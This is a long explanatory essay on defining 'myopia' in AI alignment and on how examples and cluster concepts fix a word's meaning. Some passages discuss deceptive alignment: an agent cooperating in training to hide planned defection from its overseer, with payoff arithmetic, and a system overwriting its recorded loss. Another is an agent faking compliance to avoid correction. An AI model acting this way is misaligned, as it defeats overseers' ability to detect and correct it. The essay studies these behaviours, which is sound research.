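Hubinger replied that even absolute myopia would not prevent deceptive alignment. He thought it mattered what an agent's goal is about. An agent with goals about the state of the world can too easily become a full agent. An agent with goals about its own experience might gather resources to simulate itself having that experience. Hubinger wanted a goal that depends only on the agent's output, not on what the output leads to.

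This would help with Wei Dai's example of a system that overwrites its recorded loss, which absolute myopia does not rule out. In the discussion under *Partial Agency*, another commenter doubted that training would produce such a system. They thought its goal would more likely be something simple that it can detect directly, just as people evolved to avoid pain rather than to spread their DNA. Dai answered that with enough training on varied questions, a system that aimed to lower its recorded loss would do better than one with a simpler goal. A third commenter suggested that the goal might shift by itself, because a system that aims to give accurate answers could learn that accuracy always matches a number in memory and start to pursue that number.

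Dai's example led Demski to think that myopia was probably a weaker condition than directionality. He later wrote that fitting beliefs to the world implies myopia, but that myopia does not fully guarantee it.

A goal about outputs excludes Dai's system only if "output" means the output as the program formally defines it, like the result of a calculation. One reader of Hubinger's reply pointed out that if the output is a pattern of atoms in a computer, a goal about it is another goal about the world.

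Demski had a deeper worry. Any goal about the world can become a goal about outputs. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible. One can give each output a score equal to the number of paperclips it is expected to lead to:

score(output) = expected value of the resulting world, given the output

This score depends only on the output, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly like one that wants paperclips. Demski assumed Hubinger meant to allow only simple scores. Hubinger agreed there was a problem, but did not think simplicity was the right test. He meant a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences".

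With that answer, myopia depends on how an agent arrives at its scores. Two systems could give every output the same score, one by estimating how closely it matches what a human would write and the other by predicting its effects. Only the first would be myopic. This is compatible with Hubinger's plan to check for myopia by looking inside a model, but it means that testing from the outside could never show whether a system is myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar point about behaviour. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal ("do not press the button" is one such goal), so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

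The definition works for the forecasters and the mapmakers. It does not separate the two choosers in Newcomb's problem, because both want money and therefore care about consequences. It also excludes both runners, since no one can train for a marathon without thinking about its effects.

### A decision theory that ignores other agents

Shimi and Hubinger made another attempt to define myopia in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). They wanted myopia in order to prevent deception, and they judged Demski's definitions too weak for that. They also had no satisfactory definition of deception, so they looked for a broader property that would rule it out even if it ruled out some harmless behaviour.

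They had planned to show what myopia is by presenting many myopic decision theories, which would have been another triangulation by examples. But one theory did so much better than the rest that they concentrated on it. They offer it as an example of what a strong enough version of myopia might look like, not as the final definition.

"Lonely CDT" modifies causal decision theory. The agent starts with a diagram of what causes what. It finds every path from its present decision to a decision by another agent, including its future self, and cuts the last link in each path. It fills in those decisions with a fixed guess, then chooses the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram. The agent can still accurately model its influence on others, because it makes the cuts only when it decides.

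Shimi and Hubinger tested this on a game in which an agent scores by matching a human's choices. The human chooses at random, unless the agent gets every round before the last wrong, in which case the human copies the agent in the last round. The last round is worth enough that the best plan is to fail the earlier rounds on purpose, and an agent using ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) would do this. A Lonely CDT agent assumes that it cannot affect the human's last choice, so it tries to match the human in every round.

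Another test involves an agent that cannot tell training from deployment. In the simplest version, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it defects in training, and its overseer stops it there. If it cooperates, it reaches deployment, where defecting earns 4. Always defecting earns 1, while defecting half the time earns 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5 on average, so an ordinary planner has a reason to cooperate sometimes and hide what it would do later. A Lonely CDT agent sees no connection between its behaviour and the overseer's decision, so it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this because the developers can then catch it in training.

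Such an agent is very limited. It cannot even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. If a human's approval determines its reward, it is indifferent between all its possible answers. Shimi and Hubinger hope it could still be useful for imitating people or other systems, which doesn't require it to influence anyone.

The theory also depends on the agent recognising which parts of the diagram are agents. If it models a human as a mechanism made of many non-agent parts, it makes no cuts and may deceive the human freely. The agent is also not necessarily short-sighted, since it might start building a paperclip factory if it already strongly expected its future self to continue the work. Shimi and Hubinger use "time-limited myopia" to mean planning only up to a fixed horizon, so the phrase has different meanings in two posts that Hubinger co-wrote in the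 same year.

The table shows which pairs each definition separates.

| Definition | Forecasters | Greedy program and planner | Mapmakers | Runners | Newcomb choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers a single question | Depends on "best" | Yes | Depends on "best" | No | No |
| Weights differ between decisions | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| No weight on later steps | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
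| Refuses Pareto improvements | Yes | Depends on the rewards | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Goal about outputs only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lonely CDT | If readers count as agents | Not reliably | No | Partly | Yes |

"Partly" for the mapmakers means the definition rules out manipulating later questions but not the current one. For the runners, it means a Lonely CDT agent has no incentive to change its own goals, but also none to keep them. The last entry for Pareto improvements is disputed because causal decision theorists deny that the person who takes both boxes has passed up anything.

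No definition clearly separates the greedy program from the planner and also separates the two choosers in Newcomb's problem from each other. These two pairs may therefore need different definitions, one about time and another about which connections an agent takes into account. The runners fit awkwardly under every definition, which is another reason to doubt that they belong in the cluster.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

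The definitions so far describe how a system makes decisions, while Richard Ngo's describes how developers train it. Xu and Hubinger call these myopic cognition and myopic training, and warn that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition.

The earlier choice between 1 now and 10 on the next step shows why. Ordinary training at γ = 0.9 favours waiting, which is worth 9. Suppose instead that developers set γ to zero, but a supervisor who can foresee the later reward scores each action immediately, giving 1 for taking the small reward and 9 for waiting. The system again learns to wait, although it never receives credit for a later reward. If it learns to predict the supervisor's scores by working out the consequences of its actions, myopic training has produced a system that plans ahead.

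Ngo showed that any such set of scores corresponds to ordinary rewards. If M(s, a) is the supervisor's score for action a in situation s, the matching reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Waiting leads to a situation where the best action scores 10, so its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Taking the small reward leads to nothing further, so its reward is 1. These are the original rewards.

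The correspondence holds only if the system can't interfere with its training. If it can raise its own reward at certain moments, ordinary training teaches it to steer towards those moments, while myopic training does not systematically do so. Ngo doubted that this would matter much in practice, because a system would be unlikely to find a way to tamper by chance unless it already wanted to.

*Non-myopia stories* gives a more realistic case. An AI adds features to a program, and a human scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. The AI may learn to make this estimate itself and choose the features that would attract the most users. It would then be planning for users who arrive long after each episode ends.

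Training could also make a myopic system far-sighted indirectly. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps, although its reward counts every colour, so it misses some stamps and scores badly. If training makes it care about blue stamps in the distant future, it has a reason to collect every colour for now to avoid correction. This raises its score, so training may reinforce the change. The post suggests that this might be easier than replacing the wrong goal with the right one.

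Even the definition of myopic training has an unclear boundary. In the comments on Ngo's post, a defender of myopic training suggested that the supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions before scoring each one. Ngo replied that this would bring back the incentive to manipulate the supervisor over several steps. The proposal is myopic if myopia means that the system does not work out for itself which actions deserve credit, but not if it means that scores do not depend on an action's actual effects. Ngo eventually called it "semi-myopia". The two agreed that myopic training was not especially likely to produce myopic cognition. The defender favored it on the grounds that people make less dangerous mistakes when they judge actions than when they design rewards.

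MONA, which Lindner discussed with Filan, is myopic in the training sense, but recent work also considers what kind of system it might produce. Redwood Research contrasts a system that seeks reward for the whole episode with one that seeks only the "return" on its current action. The return is the sum of discounted rewards from that action onwards, so the second system may still look ahead, but it is narrower because it doesn't try to improve the scores of its other actions. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the two systems behave identically. Developers could try to produce the narrower one by using MONA to give different actions different incentives. Redwood Research thinks it might be safer, since a single action offers little opportunity to take over, but puts little trust in this because the system might still cooperate across actions.

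Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) uses "myopic" in another sense, for a model that cares only about doing well in ways people can verify soon after it answers. This kind of myopia is an obstacle because the model has little reason to work hard on a question that will take years to resolve. The paper proposes asking the model at each time step what it will predict at the next one, then scoring its answer against that next prediction once it is made. The last prediction is scored against what actually happens.

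## How a set of examples narrows down a meaning

Demski hoped that a handful of examples would lead readers to one idea. In a forum discussion, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave advice on how many cases this takes and how to choose them. The discussion was about deconfusion, alignment researchers' word for making a topic possible to think about without talking nonsense. Wentworth said he did not generally expect to deconfuse a concept with fewer than three use-cases, and compared the process to triangulating a point on a map.

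A use-case is a problem for which someone needs the concept. Wentworth studies use-cases one at a time, because each makes different constraints easy to notice, and then checks whether those constraints also make sense in the others. When another participant asked whether the cases should be independent, Wentworth agreed and said he usually looks for cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

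### Bearings on a map

A lost walker can find their position with a map, a compass and two landmarks. They take a compass bearing to a church, then draw a line on the map through the church along that bearing. They are somewhere on that line. A line through a second landmark crosses the first at their position, and a line through a third landmark checks the other two.

The advice to choose different cases also applies to landmarks on a map. Suppose both landmarks are 5 kilometres away and the walker misreads one direction by one degree. The mistake moves the crossing by about 90 metres if the two directions are at right angles, but by about 500 metres if they are only 10 degrees apart. Three greedy algorithms would be like landmarks in nearly the same direction, because they share so many features that a reader could not tell which ones myopia involves.

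Someone reading a list of examples can't assume that there is exactly one meaning to find. The examples may share no important feature, as can happen with a cluster concept, or they may share many, and nothing warns the reader in either case. By contrast, a walker who finds their position by drawing lines on a map from three landmarks knows that there is exactly one point to find. If the lines form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting, the walker knows that something has gone wrong.

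Wentworth's way of choosing cases doesn't remove this problem. A researcher picks cases because they seem to involve one phenomenon, so it is no surprise if the finished list seems to as well. If the first impression was wrong, the list will repeat the mistake.

### Counting the concepts that fit

Suppose cases differ only in three yes-or-no features, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of case. A concept puts each kind either inside or outside, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Each new kind that someone labels halves the number of concepts that still fit. After someone has labelled five of the eight kinds, 2³ = 8 concepts remain, one for each way of labelling the other three.

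Demski's examples do slightly worse than this. Suppose the three features are whether the ignored effect is in the future, whether the ignored route is causal, and whether the system does worse by ignoring it. The answers are yes, yes and yes for the greedy program; no, yes and yes for the forecaster with a stop-gradient; no, no and usually yes for the person who takes both of Newcomb's boxes; and yes, yes and no for the would-be runner. The mapmaker adds no new kind, because building a bridge takes time, which puts this case with either the greedy program or the runner. The five examples therefore cover four of the eight kinds. This leaves four undecided, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit the examples.

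One of the 16 meanings applies to all eight kinds, so it fits every positive example that could be added. Only a contrast case, an example that everyone agrees to leave out, can eliminate it.

Real cases have many more than three features. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines learning which days are good for tennis. Days differ in sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature (warm or cold), humidity (normal or high) and wind (strong or weak). This gives 24 kinds of day and 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible concepts. The learner hears about three humid days. Two were sunny and warm, one with strong wind and the other with weak wind, and both were good for tennis. The third was rainy and cold with strong wind, and it was bad for tennis. More than two million of the possible concepts still fit these three examples.

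A learner who considers only simple rules does much better. Suppose that, for each feature, a rule either requires a particular value or ignores the feature. There are only 109 such rules, including the rule that no day is good, and six of them fit the three days. The six include "sunny days" and "warm days", since both good days were sunny and warm. Learning whether a sunny but cold day is good would decide between them.

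The difference becomes much larger as features are added. With forty yes-or-no features, Yudkowsky calculates that 64 examples could be enough to find a simple rule, if each one eliminated half of the remaining rules. A learner who considered every possible concept would need more than a trillion. Yudkowsky concludes that learning depends almost entirely on what the learner rules out in advance. But a learner who considers only these simple rules can never learn "sunny or warm". Similarly, a reader who assumes that myopia must be about time can't learn Demski's concept, however many examples they see.

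### The number game

People rule out most concepts in advance, and different people often rule out the same ones. Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* showed this with a game in which eight people saw examples of numbers that a computer program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

When the only example was 16, people's answers were vague. They thought the program was more likely to accept 8 than 9, and 17 than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that it accepted only powers of two, though the examples also fit "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80". After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no obvious rule, they accepted numbers in the same range and became doubtful about numbers two or three beyond either end.

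Tenenbaum explains these answers with two quantities. One is the concept's prior probability, meaning how plausible it was before any examples appeared. The other is how probable the examples would be if the concept were the right one. The learner multiplies the two for every concept and compares the results. If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, then for n examples that all belong to the concept the second quantity is

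(1 / size of the concept)ⁿ

A smaller concept that fits the examples makes them more probable than a larger one does, and its advantage grows with each example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Murphy (2006) works through it for numbers from 1 to 100 in *Bayesian concept learning*.

| Concept | Numbers in it | Chance of drawing 16 | Chance of drawing 16, 8, 2 and 64 in order |
|---|---|---|---|
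| Powers of two from 2 to 64, except 32 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |

The example 16 favours powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. All four examples together favour powers of two by about 4,800 to 1, because they would be very unlikely to all be powers of two if the program accepted every even number. Someone who first thought even numbers ten times as plausible would still lean slightly towards them after seeing 16, but would favour powers of two by about 480 to 1 after seeing all four.

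The size principle alone would give the wrong answer, however, because "powers of two except 32" is smaller still and makes the four examples about twice as probable. People reject it because it seems contrived, which is a judgement about prior probability. Such judgements depend on context. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from a rule in arithmetic, 400 probably belongs with them and 1183 doesn't. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 probably belongs and 400 doesn't.

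Tenenbaum's model matched people's ratings closely, and it did even better in an experiment with made-up words. People who saw one toy animal called a "blicket" applied the word loosely to similar things, while those who saw three dalmatians called "blickets" applied it only to dalmatians. The number game had a small sample of eight people, but the larger difficulty in applying these results to myopia is that the participants in both experiments already had concepts such as "power of two" and "dalmatian". As Murphy points out, a child and a mathematics professor could see the same numbers and reach different conclusions. An expert in decision theory and a newcomer to alignment may differ just as much in what they conclude from Demski's list.

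### Who chose the examples

The ratio of 4,800 to 1 also depends on the program drawing its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. If someone instead drew numbers at random from 1 to 100 and the program only labelled them, four powers of two in a row would be equally unlikely under every rule, so they would not favour one rule over another. Murphy describes a learner who makes this assumption and considers three concepts equally plausible: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers up to 100. Even after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, this learner gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 a one-third chance, and seeing more powers of two would not change those probabilities.

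An advocate's examples have a similar problem. Suppose the advocate wants listeners to think of powers of two, and would choose four of them at random even if the program accepted every even number. The four examples are then equally probable under both concepts, so the ratio falls from 4,800:1 to 1:1. The examples still prove that these four numbers belong, but the absence of 10 or 38 is no longer evidence for powers of two.

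A listener doesn't have to be sure that they are dealing with an advocate for this to matter. If they think there is a chance s that the speaker is one, and otherwise expect random examples, the ratio becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/4,800)

At s = 0.1 this is about 10. A one-in-ten suspicion therefore removes nearly all of the evidence that the size principle provided.

People who propose a new concept choose examples that show the idea clearly and leave out those that would confuse matters. This can be honest, but it means readers cannot assume that a missing case falls outside the concept. For instance, Demski's list doesn't include an ordinary program for recognising photographs, and readers can't tell from this whether such a program is myopic.

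Teachers also choose their examples, but they do so to prevent misunderstanding. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models a teacher who picks the examples that most increase the learner's confidence in the right concept, and a learner who knows the teacher is doing this. A teacher with even numbers in mind would be unlikely to choose 16, 8, 2 and 64, because the learner could think the concept was powers of two, and including 10 or 38 would prevent that mistake. Those four numbers can therefore be even stronger evidence for powers of two when a helpful teacher chooses them than when they are drawn at random.

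Even infants seem to treat teaching differently from other behaviour. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in plain view, hid it under another. Ten-month-olds tend to keep searching under the first container. They did so much less when the adult had not called their names or looked back and forth between them and the container, which suggests that infants who got these cues took the earlier rounds as a lesson about where the toy goes.

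In this model, the teacher already knows the concept, though not necessarily its definition. Native speakers can give good examples of grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules. But Demski was not sure of all his own examples, so a reader who assumes he chose each one to rule out a misreading, as a teacher would, would be giving the list too much credit.

### Teaching with contrast cases

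*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a set of concepts as the smallest number of labelled examples with which a teacher can convey any concept in the set, including the hardest one. The examples must work for any learner who never contradicts them, so the teacher and learner cannot rely on a code agreed beforehand.

Goldman and Kearns work out how many examples a teacher needs for a rule that requires certain features to have particular values and ignores the rest. If the rule has r required features and ignores at least one other, the teacher needs r + 2 examples. Two are positive examples that agree on every required feature and differ in everything else. The others are negative, one for each required feature, and each differs from a positive example only in that feature. They illustrate this with five features, written as 1 for yes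 and 0 for no, and a rule that requires the first to be 0 and the second and fifth to be 1.

| Case | Inside or outside? | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 1 | Inside | The rule accepts this combination |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | Inside | The third and fourth features don't matter |
| 1 1 0 0 1 | Outside | The first must be 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | Outside | The second must be 1 |
| 0 1 0 0 0 | Outside | The fifth must be 1 |

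These five cases identify one rule out of 243. A learner who considered every possible concept would still have more than 130 million left.

Parents use both techniques to teach colour words. David Hitchcock notes in *Definition* that picture books teach "yellow" with objects that have only their colour in common. Parents also point to crayons that are identical except for their colour, and name the colour of each. The yellow objects work like the two positive examples in the table, and the crayons work like the negative ones.

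Wentworth's advice covers only positive examples. Making these very different shows which features don't matter, but contrast cases are needed to show which features do. The best contrast cases are as similar as possible to the positive ones. Hitchcock recommends that people who explain terms by example use varied typical examples, non-examples that are easy to mislabel, and borderline cases. Hitchcock's model is a crime-reporting handbook from the FBI, which collects statistics from 17,000 agencies under many different criminal codes. The handbook defines murder and non-negligent manslaughter as the wilful killing of one human being by another, and then describes specific incidents. The category includes the death of a man who falls after someone knocks him through a window in a fight, but not that of a man who shoots himself.

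Contrast cases can't always keep the list of examples short. Goldman and Kearns describe a learner choosing between a concept that includes everything and concepts that each leave out exactly one thing. The teacher can identify a concept that leaves something out by pointing to the missing thing, but to identify the concept that includes everything, the teacher has to go through every case, because any case not yet mentioned might be the exception. Someone who claims that a concept has no exceptions is therefore relying on readers not to expect strange ones.

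### Defining consciousness by example

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used positive and negative examples to define a much harder concept, phenomenal consciousness, in his 2016 paper *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. Phenomenal consciousness is roughly what people have when they see a colour or feel a pain. Another philosopher, Keith Frankish, had argued that it does not really exist, and that its defenders either add doubtful claims to the idea, such as that experiences are not physical, or weaken it until nothing distinctive remains. Schwitzgebel wanted a definition that avoided both problems.

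He rejected the usual kinds of definition. "Rectangle" breaks down into simpler concepts, but phenomenal consciousness doesn't seem to, and any breakdown would assume the answer to a question researchers still dispute. "Heart" can be defined as the organ that pumps blood, but there is no agreement on what consciousness does. Synonyms such as "qualia" raise the same difficulty as the original term.

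Schwitzgebel's positive examples include seeing black text on a page, imagining the tune of "Happy Birthday", feeling sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, craving a dessert, and dreaming. The negative examples include fingernail growth and the release of growth hormones. Some of the negative examples are mental, such as a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, or the brain's response to an image that appears for a few milliseconds before another covers it. Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious feature, in ordinary thinking about the mind, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

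He says this works only if the examples are varied and include negative ones, and the positive examples have something important in common rather than being a "hodgepodge". There must also be a single obvious category that the audience will settle on. When he draws rectangles for his eight-year-old daughter in blue ink on the left of the page, she could in principle decide that "rectangle" means a rectangular thing on the left, but he relies on her not to.

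Schwitzgebel leaves disputed cases off both lists. One disputed case is whether people are conscious of their feet in their shoes when they aren't paying attention to them. Some researchers think people always are, and others think people are conscious only of what they attend to. He also leaves open whether snails are conscious. He considers this openness essential, because a definition should not settle questions that people can still reasonably wonder about.

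In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish replied that Schwitzgebel had identified exactly what theories of consciousness should explain, in terms both sides could accept. But he argued that because the definition was neutral, it could not show that phenomenal consciousness exists in the sense he denies. Frankish agreed that the positive examples may share a feature, which he took to be whatever leads people to judge, wrongly, that their experiences have special phenomenal properties. On this view, the examples pick out a neutral target for research without supplying a substantive concept of it.

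Frankish's reply shows that a definition by example can get two people to agree on every case while they still disagree completely about what the cases have in common. Their agreement is a reasonable place to begin an investigation, since they know they are investigating the same thing, but it doesn't bring them closer to a theory.

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, accepts definition by example as harmless but doubts that the categories are as clear as Schwitzgebel suggests. Schwitzgebel lists pictures among the things that are not furniture, but they at first seemed to Tomasik to be furniture. Tomasik also questions Schwitzgebel's negative examples of consciousness, such as hormone release. He argues that if snails might be conscious, so might the parts of the human brain that control hormones, so it is too early to treat hormone release as a settled case of something that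 isn't conscious. Schwitzgebel partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that if a negative example turned out to be conscious, the term could still mean the feature that people had wrongly thought the example lacked.

Tomasik also objects that people can sort cases consistently without the category being real. Members of a religion may agree that humans have souls and rocks do not, but their agreement is not evidence that souls exist. He warns against extending a category far beyond its examples. An image classifier trained on deciduous and evergreen trees might sort new trees well, but there is no good answer to whether a dandelion is deciduous or evergreen. Almost all of Schwitzgebel's examples come from human minds, so Tomasik thinks they are a poor guide to whether other kinds of mind are conscious.

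### Myopia by the same standards

Demski's examples differ in timing, causality and whether they concern learning or decisions, so they easily meet the condition that examples should vary. In Goldman and Kearns's terms, they include nearly all the positive examples needed to teach the concept.

The two items about fit each include a mistake to avoid, but the list has no other negative examples, so readers have to come up with their own. Some are easy to label. For example, a program that looks ahead and pays out 6 cents as two 3s is clearly not greedy. Harder cases are more useful because they separate meanings that the five examples don't distinguish.

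| Possible contrast case | Is it myopic? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster that exploits its readers' reactions and announces zero | Yes, if only the next reward matters to it; no, by the stop-gradient example | Whether myopia is about time or about routes |
| A program that tries to plan ahead but lacks the computing power | No, since Demski did not want to include mere lack of intelligence | Whether any failure to look ahead is enough |
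| A weather forecaster whose forecasts affect nothing | Unclear | Whether there has to be a route to ignore |
| A Lonely CDT agent whose only reward is a human's approval | Unclear | Whether the system has to use some other route |

A reader who saw the first row would have seen immediately that the word had two meanings. The last two rows may have no settled answer, but Hitchcock would still include them as borderline cases because they show where the concept is vague.

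Schwitzgebel's other conditions are harder to meet. He could avoid disputed examples because there are plenty of undisputed ones, whereas Shah rejected Demski's example about beliefs and Demski had doubts about two of the others. Schwitzgebel could also count on his readers to have the concept already, since they have all had experiences, so his examples only have to direct their attention to something familiar. Readers of Demski's list would naturally connect "myopia" with short-sightedness, which fits only some of the examples. The pattern that fits better is a system treating something it affects as constant. People don't use that category in everyday life, so even a careful reader new to the subject could miss it.

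More contrast cases would help a reader rule out short-sightedness as the answer, though they would not make the pattern obvious. Demski could have marked these cases as provisional, since a firm decision about what the term excludes is already part of a definition and might seem too definite for a focusing object. Tomasik similarly recommends revising both lists of examples about consciousness as researchers learn more. Provisional cases would still have shown readers which systems Demski was inclined to leave out, and readers could have argued with him about them.

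## Cluster concepts and the case of goal-directedness

More contrast cases would help readers only if myopia has a single meaning, and a comparison of Demski's five examples found no feature that was the same in all of them. The word can still be useful. Many philosophers think ordinary words work well even when the things they apply to share no single feature.

### Games, art and furniture

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that games have many overlapping similarities but no feature common to all of them. Chess and football have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it has no opponent. Tennis and chess take very different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost none. He called these similarities family resemblances, because relatives can look alike when some have the same nose and others have the same walk.

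The philosopher Bernard Suits thought Wittgenstein had given up too early. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a rule against it. The child at the wall fits this definition too. Ring-a-ring-a-roses doesn't, and Suits was content to call it something closer to a dance. Failing to find a common feature therefore doesn't prove there is none, but finding one may mean excluding some of the cases. A candidate for myopia is "treats something it affects as constant", which would probably exclude the would-be runner.

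Berys Gaut agreed with Wittgenstein about art. *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000) lists ten properties that count towards something's being art, including beauty, emotional expression, originality, skill and the intention to make art. A work must have at least one of them, but no particular one. Having all ten is enough, and so are some smaller combinations. Naming the properties matters because resemblance alone is too easy to find, even between a teapot and the Moon, which are both round.

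Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested whether everyday categories have this structure in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They took 20 items from each of six categories, such as fruit, vehicles and furniture, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. The scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with other people's ratings of how good an example each item was. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. For fruit the numbers were 16 and zero.

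The experiment shows that typical members have more in common with the rest of their category than atypical ones do. It is much weaker evidence about what makes something a member, since all the items were on the lists from the start. Pictures were on the furniture list, ranked seventeenth out of 20 for typicality, but that doesn't settle whether Tomasik was right to think of them as furniture.

Graded ratings also don't show that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman made this point with odd numbers in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), people rated 3 an average of 1.6 as an example of an odd number, and 447 an average of 3.7. In a further experiment, people who had just agreed that a number is either odd or not still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Attribute lists are limited too, because people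 write down what comes to mind, and hardly anyone would come up with Suits's definition in a minute and a half. So if most researchers rate the greedy algorithm as the best example of myopia, their ratings are not evidence about whether the choosers in Newcomb's problem count as myopic.

### Counting features

A cluster concept can be written as a sum. Let x₁ be 1 if a thing has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others, and give each feature a weight w. The thing belongs if

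w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where t is a threshold. If every weight is 1, then t is simply the number of features a member needs. A textbook definition is the special case in which t equals n, so that a member needs them all.

Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. The table shows how many of these qualify as the threshold falls.

| Features needed, out of five | Combinations that qualify | Features any two members must share |
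|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 0 |
| 1 | 31 | 0 |

Under "any three of five", 16 combinations of features qualify, of which 10 have exactly three features, 5 have four and 1 has all five. Any two members must share at least one feature, because each has at least three of the five. Three members may have no feature common to all of them. If the features are A to E, for example, ABC and CDE share only C, which ABD lacks. Under "any two of five", even two members may have nothing in common, as with AB and CD.

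Demski's examples cause a further problem for this formula. Consider two features: the mismatch concerns beliefs (rather than goals), and the system changes the world (rather than itself). The careful mapmaker has only the first feature and the runner who trains has only the second, and both are supposed to fall under the concept. The mapmaker who builds the bridge has both features and the runner who gives up has neither, and both are supposed to fall outside it. If each feature alone reaches a positive threshold, both together must also reach it, so no choice of weights sorts these four cases correctly. One could add a feature such as "leaves alone whatever it ought to leave alone", but that is what a definition was meant to explain.

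### The objection that anything gets in

The bottom of the table illustrates a common complaint about cluster concepts, that they can exclude too little. "Any one of five" excludes only one combination out of 32. A defender can also loosen a cluster without changing the threshold, by adding a feature whenever an awkward case arises. "Any three of five" admits half of all combinations, but "any three of ten" admits 968 out of 1,024, or about 95%.

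Gaut replied by separating the form of the account from its content. If a counterexample shows that the list of properties is wrong, one can correct the list and still hold that art is a cluster concept. This is fair, but an account that can survive every counterexample this way is not very informative. A defender does better to fix the list and the threshold in advance and to name some contrast cases that the concept must exclude. Any case the account then misclassifies is evidence against it.

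Critics also point out that "any three of five" is itself a definition, because it gives necessary and sufficient conditions. Wittgenstein considered a similar move and dismissed it as playing with words. An engineer might be less dismissive, since an overseer could check such a rule. However, the rule includes no explanation of why these features belong together.

Richard Boyd's main example of a natural kind was biological species. Tigers tend to have stripes, sharp teeth and a taste for meat, but a tiger can lack any of these and still be a tiger. The features occur together because of common descent, interbreeding and similar ways of life. Boyd called a group of features held together by such causes a homeostatic property cluster. The causes limit membership, so a striped robot with sharp teeth is not a tiger, however many of the features it has. They also make the concept useful for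 prediction, because they give someone who has seen half of a tiger's features good reason to expect the others.

### Five tests for goal-directedness

Alignment researchers have had this argument about goal-directedness, which is roughly the property of pursuing a goal rather than just reacting. Many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous depend on it, because a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Rohin Shah, who questioned whether advanced AI must be goal-directed, admitted to relying on fuzzy intuitions about which systems count.

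In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman went through what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written, and extracted five tests for any proposed definition:

- **Goals:** not every utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) can count as a goal. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else, so otherwise every system would qualify.
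- **Explanation:** the more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour, compared with a description of its mechanism.
- **Generalisation:** a goal-directed system should adapt when its circumstances change.
- **Far-sightedness:** more goal-directed systems should care about longer timescales.
- **Competence:** a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but more goal-directed systems should pursue theirs more efficiently.

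Far-sightedness as a criterion for goal-directedness came almost entirely from the alignment literature. In other fields, an animal that wants food now is as goal-directed as one that stores it for winter. The greedy program is therefore a disputed case on this criterion too, since it pursues only the largest coin and ignores what comes later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, objected to collecting intuitions at all. Kokotajlo wanted a definition that made the standard arguments about AI risk work, and thought that if no definition did, that counted against the arguments. Shimi replied that this approach would lead back to the intuition that needed clarifying, because the risk arguments Shimi had examined all assumed that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals.

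A commenter on Shimi's reply thought the two approaches were not very different and that the search for one fundamental property was a mistake. The commenter wrote that nobody has a formal definition of tables or democracy, and nobody should expect one of agency. The commenter preferred to treat agency as a "nebulous cluster of traits", ask which traits are useful to include, and study how they interact. For safety, that meant finding traits that make a system much more dangerous without making it much more capable, and designing training to prevent them. Shimi conceded that the distinction between the approaches was shaky, but still expected to find a core concept that people could adapt to different uses. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi withdrew the case against starting from applications.

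### What the formal measures measure

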